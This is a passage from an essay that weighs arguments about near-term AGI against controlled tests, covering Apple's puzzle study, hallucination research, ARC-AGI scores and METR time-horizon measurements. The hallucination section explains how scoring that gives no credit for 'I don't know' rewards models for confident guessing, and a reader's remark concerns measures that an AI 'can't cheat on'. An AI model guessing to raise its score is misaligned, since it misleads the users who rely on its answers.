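Lunt's objection concerns a model's memory while it is thinking, rather than its ability to learn over months. Lunt distinguished shallow thinking, which covers recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind finds new and useful connections. Deep thinking produces good jokes and scientific breakthroughs, and Lunt thought language models were terrible at it because of how they work.

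Each time a model produces a word, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each can do only a few operations. Lunt illustrates this limit with the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1. A model that hasn't memorized this number can't work it out in a single pass.

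A model that reasons in writing can do it easily by writing down every step. Lunt called this a hack and compared it to solving a hard problem when, every ten seconds, you have to write down one word and then forget everything else. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because a transformer stores internal results from earlier words and uses them to choose later ones. But it can't send the output of its last layer back to its first, except through the word it has just written.

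One reader also questioned whether depth is the problem. A conscious human reaction takes about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about one millisecond to affect its neighbors, so the reaction can involve at most about 200 steps in a row. By this measure, the brain isn't much deeper than GPT-3.

Lunt knew that AI 2027 expects neuralese to remove this bottleneck, and agreed that it would help. But networks that feed their results back into themselves are slower to train, because a computer can't process all the words at once. Lunt expected no superintelligence until companies had switched to a new architecture, and didn't think the switch would be simple. One of the scenario's authors replied that in 2023 and 2024, friends at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had generally said such designs were a few years away, but admitted that this was a small, unscientific sample.

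Lunt conceded that the whole case rested on intuition, but it produced a testable prediction that, through the end of 2027, AI would not generate important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. One AI 2027 author agreed that this was more likely than not. Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that both were too cautious, and that reasoning in words can go much further than Lunt's comparison implies.

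### Would a new paradigm take long to find?

Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI would not be far away even if at least one of these skeptics is right and it needs something as new as the transformer once was. He and Marcus had discussed similar questions before. Marcus answered the title question of his *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so".

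Alexander estimated the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. It can be put as a formula. Suppose that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances, and T years have passed since the last one. The next arrives within t years if the gap is shorter than T + t, which means that we are already more than T / (T + t) of the way through it. Since every point in the gap is equally likely, the chance of this is:

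1 − T / (T + t) = t / (T + t)

Transformers were nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Both match his figures. He put modern deep learning at 16 years old and gave a 25% chance of an advance of that size within about five years. The table applies the rule to two other advances on his list.

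| Size of the advance needed | Year of the last one | Chance within 2 years | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (reasoning in written steps) | 2024 | 50% | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 18% | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 11% | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer neural network | 1967 | 3% | 20 years | 59 years |

The answer depends almost entirely on the size of the advance, which nobody knows. LeCun would probably choose the second row, since Alexander reads him as expecting AGI from deep learning without language models. Marcus, who wants to combine deep learning with something else, may belong in the third row. In both rows, AGI looks unlikely by the end of 2027 but is entirely possible in the early 2030s. The need for a new paradigm is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt the scenario's exact dates,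 but it hardly justifies ignoring AGI until 2050.

The rule uses very little information. It doesn't account for AI having far more researchers and money than in 2010, which Alexander thought would make the next advance come sooner. It also leaves out the time needed to turn a discovery into a working product. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years. Alexander replied that most of that time was spent scaling up, and that companies now have the computers ready. This is plausible, but the first version of a new method often works badly for reasons other than a lack of computing power, and continual learning in particular may need a lot of debugging.

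He also argued that companies have no reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he said, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and then progress would resume from the same point. He didn't name any of these proposals. One of them may be good enough, but a company would find out only by building it at scale.

A commenter on *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* argued that people expect AGI soon because language models have been so successful. Without that success, the commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method in five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. This is a fair warning against keeping the short timeline after discarding the evidence for it. But language models that fell short of AGI could still be very useful for finding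 what comes next, and this is the answer that *AI 2027* relies on most.

### Automating research before fixing the models

AI 2027 relies on more than scale, since its AIs help develop daily learning and a new form of memory. Kokotajlo defended this view in a November 2026 conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He put full automation of AI research in 2027 at slightly more likely than not (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). After that, he expected limitations such as models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly", leading to AIs that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

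This answers all four arguments, but only if AI can do the research while it still has the limitations. An AI that forgets each day's lessons might be a bad researcher for the same reason it is a bad video editor. Patel had held something close to that view, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

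Patel did not change his mind about what models lack, and he still thinks they are worse than people at almost everything. But he came to see AI research as one of the few things they could master anyway. Part of the evidence was reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI already did a large amount of work in their own research. The rapid progress in mathematics seems to have affected him more. He traced it from models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to the Millennium Prize problem that an AI solved in 88 hours.

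Mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, so Ord's complaint is serious in their field. Patel argued that the priorities are reversed in AI research, because companies want a recipe that trains a better model and care little whether a theory explains it. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas is therefore very valuable, he said. His example was the transformer, which his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

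Patel's readers objected that AI research is harder to check than he supposed. One, Cindy Wu, wrote that most of the work of making AGI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that an AI can't cheat on. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in early-stage training between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic data, which machine learning researchers did without expertise in other fields.

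His measures suit some missing abilities better than others. A video game takes hours, so an AI could test thousands of ways to learn games faster. Testing whether an employee-like AI improves over six months takes six months, unless researchers build a realistic simulation of the job that runs faster. Continual learning could therefore be among the last missing abilities that AI gains.

Patel's change of view is also not independent confirmation of the scenario, because Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, worked with him on significant parts of the essay.

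Erdil heard much the same case and was not persuaded. He gives a 10–20% chance that over the next three years AI will improve itself enormously without more computing power or real-world data, and thinks the evidence doesn't support a higher estimate. His median for full automation is 2040. Yet he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Those abilities would seriously weaken Chollet's and LeCun's arguments. Erdil's later date would still stand if both men were wrong, because it depends on how quickly AI can accelerate AI research.

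### Observations that would settle the arguments

All four arguments make predictions, though the skeptics have not always stated them precisely enough to test. These are reasonable versions:

| Argument | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks fail outside the range of their training data (Marcus) | Larger models still fail when a problem changes in some respect that never varied in training | AI invents concepts or whole fields that experts adopt, in addition to answering questions people have posed |
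| Text doesn't yield a model of the physical world (LeCun) | Robots that run on language models need long training for each new chore, while those with a separate world model need little | A robot that runs on a language model learns an unfamiliar chore with about as much practice as a person |
| Skill is not efficient learning (Chollet) | Models match people only on kinds of test that their developers could prepare for | Models match people, with no more practice, on open-ended tasks whose format the developers didn't know |
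| Models don't learn lastingly (Patel, Byrnes) | After six months in a job, an AI still makes mistakes that its manager corrected in the first | The AI improves about as fast as a new employee, whether through notes or changed weights |

Lunt's version needs a separate test, because it concerns thinking within a single problem. A long run of important discoveries by models that reason only in words would refute it. If such discoveries came only after companies adopted something like neuralese, Lunt would have been right about the need for a new architecture.

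If scaling stops working and several companies then spend years without finding a replacement, Alexander will have been wrong in his reply about the existing proposals. If AI takes over research at a leading company while it still can't learn to edit Patel's videos, the skeptics will have been right about the models but wrong about how much delay this limitation would cause.

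## Controlled tests of hallucination and of reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Skeptics who say that language models fail on unfamiliar problems can cite controlled tests, in which researchers choose the problems and can check every answer. Apple published one of the best-known tests in June 2025, two months after AI 2027 appeared.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that models could not have memorized. They suspected that math benchmarks had leaked into training data, partly because models did worse on the 2025 edition of an American math exam than on the 2024 edition, while people did better. So they chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and wrote simulators to check every move.

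In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never be placed on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

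The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, taking 25 samples at each level of difficulty. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds scored zero past a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks and began to fail at around eight.

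Difficulty alone doesn't explain some of the team's findings. As the puzzles neared the point where the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when they were given the solution procedure and only had to carry it out. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle whose whole solution takes 11. The team thought this was probably because the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models' success depended more on a puzzle's familiarity than on its difficulty, much as Marcus would predict.

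### The replies to Apple

Alex Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen found that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. Their main result for the puzzle still holds, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

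Lawsen also argued that models were running out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 14. Apple removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But Lawsen conceded that most models failed before nine disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. He then suggested that models were stopping before reaching the limit, since one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

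The errors don't fit that explanation very well. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They also tested whether the randomness with which models normally choose words caused the failures. With that randomness, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. Without it, the model collapsed at eight.

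Lawsen's last objection was that the puzzle tests how well a model can type out a long list of moves. He asked several models for a short computer program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he admitted running too few trials for firm statistics. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a standard program for the puzzle appears in many textbooks. Apple's team had excluded such programs for much the same reason, comparing them to software that would do the integration for a student on a math exam.

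For AI 2027, though, writing the program is closer to the relevant skill, because an AI that automates research would never list 32,767 moves by hand. The experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long, exact procedures without tools, a weakness that matters when errors build up over a long task. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could design or code experiments.

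Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well that ability shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs but fails a test of this because she misunderstands the question. Models can likewise fail because of a prompt's format or a limit on their output. Success may not show competence either, since a model that recites the Hanoi program may be unable to work out a program for a new puzzle.

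### Why models guess

Hallucination needs a separate explanation, because many false statements involve no reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such errors first to the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a test in which a model sees statements, half of them valid and half false, and has to say which are which. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model assigns it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

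error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the yes/no test − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday it is tiny, because there are only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. If a birthday never appeared in the training data and follows no pattern, the model can only guess at random on the yes/no test, so it is wrong half the time. Twice that error rate is one, and the other two terms are small, so the model should be wrong almost always when it writes a date. This is consistent with picking a date at random, which gives a wrong answer 364 times out of 365.

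The researchers estimate how many facts are missing in this way using a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Some errors with other causes are easier to fix. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because models process text in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

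Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a model is given 100 four-option questions that it can't answer, with one point for each correct choice. If it guesses every time, it will score about 25 points and make about 75 false statements, while a model that always says "I don't know" will score zero. A company that wants high scores will therefore end up with a model that guesses.

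Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. If p is the model's chance of being right, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × penalty. The table shows this score for a model that can only guess, one that has narrowed the options to two, and one with fairly high confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 3 points |
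|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" always scores zero, so it is never the best answer unless wrong answers are penalized. With a penalty of one point, answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above 50%, and with three points, only above 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) sets this threshold at t. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

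Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose products hallucinate, so an explanation that puts much of the blame on benchmarks is convenient for their employer. The argument about incentives is still sound, but it is less clear how much of the problem it explains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it with two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement over truth. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can give the correct output for every possible input.

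Despite that proof, a model can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. The proof also doesn't establish how often errors must happen. A model that hallucinated once in a million answers would satisfy the theorem and would hardly slow down AI research.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a test of factual knowledge with a scoring system roughly like the one Kalai and colleagues recommend (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets zero for declining to answer. The test covers subjects such as law, health, business and software.

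At the start of November 2026, the lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46. If the scoring rule is unchanged, it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, and therefore hallucinated on roughly two-thirds of those it didn't answer correctly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, for a net score of 54. An ordinary benchmark, which counts only correct answers, would put Claude nine points ahead, though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

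So a low hallucination rate was possible by late 2026, but the best-informed model didn't have one. That fits the account of Kalai and colleagues better than the view that hallucination is an unchangeable property of language models. But models can learn when to say "I don't know" most easily on questions with short factual answers. This test doesn't cover false claims in the middle of a long analysis, which are harder to detect.

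Companies' own figures call for some caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that within hours the figures had changed to 2% and 9.4%. Both versions show a large improvement, but such a large revision so soon after publication suggests that the figures are not very precise.

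### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it knows. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The second version has more complex rules. The third, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with games that have no instructions, so the player must explore, work out the goal and plan.

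Scaling alone barely raised scores on the first version. Chollet noted that they had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). At that rate, a perfect score would have taken another 76 years. But in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples, which makes the result somewhat less impressive, though the scored puzzles were different.

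AI systems took about a year and a half to solve the second version. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24%. Commercial models could use far more computing power, and in December 2025 ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6%. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, at $30 per puzzle. In September 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 95%. The small systems in the competition also caught up, with a winning score of 91.25% in December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

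Scores rose faster on the third version, ARC-AGI-3. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% when the software also kept the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

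| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | Less than a year |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% (Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Nine months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning kept (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Four months |

Which of Astra's two scores is fairer is debatable. The higher one may be closer to human conditions, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage without that help, and now publishes both scores. The choice matters a lot for weaker models. OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by changing those two settings. With the changes, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. Much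 of its apparent inability to learn had come from not remembering what it had just worked out.

The human comparison is also demanding because it leaves out anyone who gave up. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Astra needed about half as many moves on average. Astra's notes describe the games' mechanics in a compact, algebra-like shorthand, which ARC Prize calls a symbolic model of each game's world. Marcus has long argued that intelligence needs symbols, and LeCun that it needs a model of the world. Astra, a language model, seems to have built a little of both, at least for small games with fixed rules.

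The history of these tests suggests that a low score is weak evidence of a long delay. GPT-5.5's 0.43% was an accurate measurement, but it could not be used to predict whether the next 60 points would take four months or ten years. Some failures do last, however. Models that answer without first writing out their reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, six years after GPT-3.

Apple's study has the same limitation. It suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers, but it tested only models from early 2025. Running the same puzzles on each new generation would be much more informative. If the collapse stayed at eight disks while models improved at everything else, that would be real evidence of a barrier. An increase from eight disks to 11 would look small on a graph, but it would mean carrying out eight times as many steps without a mistake.

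### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

High scores can also mislead. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. They tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

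The gap implies that on about one question in nine, the models are usually right but sometimes wrong. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, it would still score 97% when asked repeatedly. The models have what psychologists call competence on these questions but don't always show it. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

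Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. This partly supports LeCun's view that language is a poor route to understanding the physical world. Weak perception matters less for AI 2027's early milestones, because code is text. The inconsistency matters more, because an agent that is right 97% of the time on easy steps will go wrong somewhere in most jobs with dozens of them, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

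### New mathematics

Models still made mistakes on easy questions, but they also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. AI helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, and in 2026 it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only link between two parts, one can choose a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

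Another result concerns prime numbers, which can be divided evenly only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. The average gap between one prime and the next is about 230 among numbers with 100 digits and about 2,300 among those with 1,000 digits. Yet mathematicians believe there are infinitely many pairs of primes only two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians can prove weaker versions that allow a larger gap.

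For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Mathematicians proved it by taking a pattern of 50 numbers, 246 from end to end, and showing that as it slides along the number line, it contains at least two primes infinitely often. A shorter pattern would give a better bound, but it has fewer positions for primes, so the proof is harder. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240. OpenAI then announced that Astra had helped to prove a bound of 186.

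No model can have memorized this proof either, because the answer was new. But the question was old and of a kind very familiar from the mathematical literature, and people had already developed methods for attacking it and agreed on how to measure progress.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but an ordinary person can solve them in minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of how much a model's skill at these games can differ from its skill at mathematics. It proved the cycle double cover conjecture, but OpenAI lists it at only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so neither result would have been a good guide to the other. Two months later Astra was good at both, which suggests that the weakness at games was not deep.

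The mathematical results also usually lack a failure rate, which benchmarks provide. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions, so its readers can calculate how often a model fails. Companies announce the conjectures that their models prove but seldom say how many others they tried. A single proof shows that a model can produce new mathematics, but estimating how often it would succeed as a researcher also requires a count of its failures.

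## Measurements of reliability on long tasks

An agent's small errors matter more on longer jobs. Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time and a 500-step job less than 1% of the time.

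The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would barely show on an ordinary benchmark, but it raises the success rate on the 100-step job from 37% to 90%. It also lets the agent take on jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. So a small gain in accuracy may turn a model that has excellent test scores but disappoints as an agent into a much more useful one.

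### A constant failure rate

Real work doesn't come in equal steps, so Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) measures a task by the time a person needs for it. Ord proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. Its success rate then decays exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work, because it has twice as long in which to fail.

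The chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T₅₀, where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting that equal to a required success rate q and taking logarithms gives the horizon at q:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the longest that METR had reported for a public model by November 2026.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon |
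|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2.3 minutes |

Under this model, the agent is 99% reliable only on tasks that take less than half an hour.

### The model against METR's measurements

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results and used it to estimate the model's 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas Ord's formula predicts a ratio of about three.

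The two agree fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, but less well for two later models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, and METR published its figures for Opus 4.5 that winter.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
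| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes | 27 minutes |

Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so anyone who needed dependable work would hardly have noticed the improvement.

Some of this gap comes from the method. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that its curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks, which tends to make 50% horizons too long and 80% horizons too short. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, a ratio of 3.5. That is close to Ord's prediction, though a single curve might not produce both of these maximum corrections.

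METR does not publish 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent scores only 98%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

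### Recovering from mistakes

The pⁿ calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but programmers make mistakes constantly and fix most of them. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat failed actions.

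If an agent recovers from errors at a steady rate, the half-life in Ord's curve changes but the shape stays the same. The shape changes if recovery gets easier or harder as a task goes on. In a long programming job, a bug from the first hour has many hours to cause a visible error, so an agent may have time to find it. The chance of failure per minute then falls as the task gets longer. It could also rise, for instance if an agent keeps building on an early misunderstanding.

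People seem to fit the first pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks in METR's data. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted a more mundane explanation, that the data mix strong and weak programmers, and the strong ones account for most of the success on long tasks.

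In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind about AI. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had added a second number, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. At k = 1 the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. Every model came out below 1, mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. The formula for the horizon becomes

T_q = T₅₀ × (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/k)

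With k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 4.1 hours instead of 8.7, and a 99% horizon of 84 seconds instead of 23 minutes. The revised curve gives higher success rates on very long tasks and lower ones on short tasks, because it puts more of the failures near the start. But the type of curve METR uses fits slightly better and can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

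A falling failure rate doesn't establish that agents recover from mistakes, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent never recovers from a mistake, and half its tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, while the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. It succeeds on 56% of two-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant, it would succeed on 31% of four-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 41%, because nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that mixtures of this kind can produce the curves behind Ord's revision.

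Repeated attempts at the same task can help test whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, two separate attempts at a two-hour task should both succeed exactly as often as one attempt at a four-hour task, even if tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear sign that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested that it rises. In the newer release, that result disappeared when the analysis used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The apparent rise could also mean that longer tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on versions of the same task that differ in length.

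### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

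On November 20 METR published results on new and much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. The paper also reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

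If the constant-rate model is right, high reliability follows fairly quickly at that pace. The 80% horizon reaches any given length about six months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon takes about 22 months. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured in early 2025, these delays would be about 11 months and three and a half years.

A task's measured length depends on whom METR times. For its earlier collections, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gave them generally the same instructions as the agents. It averaged the times of those who succeeded and used estimates for tasks without reliable timings. The professionals knew as little about the project as a new contractor would, so an employee who already knew the code would probably finish sooner. A 27-hour horizon therefore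 covers less than 27 hours of an experienced employee's work.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that counting these attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of improvement is better established than the length of the horizons.

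The November update also tested work that a computer can't easily score. METR (2026) had already used some tasks of this kind in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. One was a restricted form of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which has a clear measure of success. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated, where there is much less to measure.

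Models did worse on judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated some newer models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's own staff would use.

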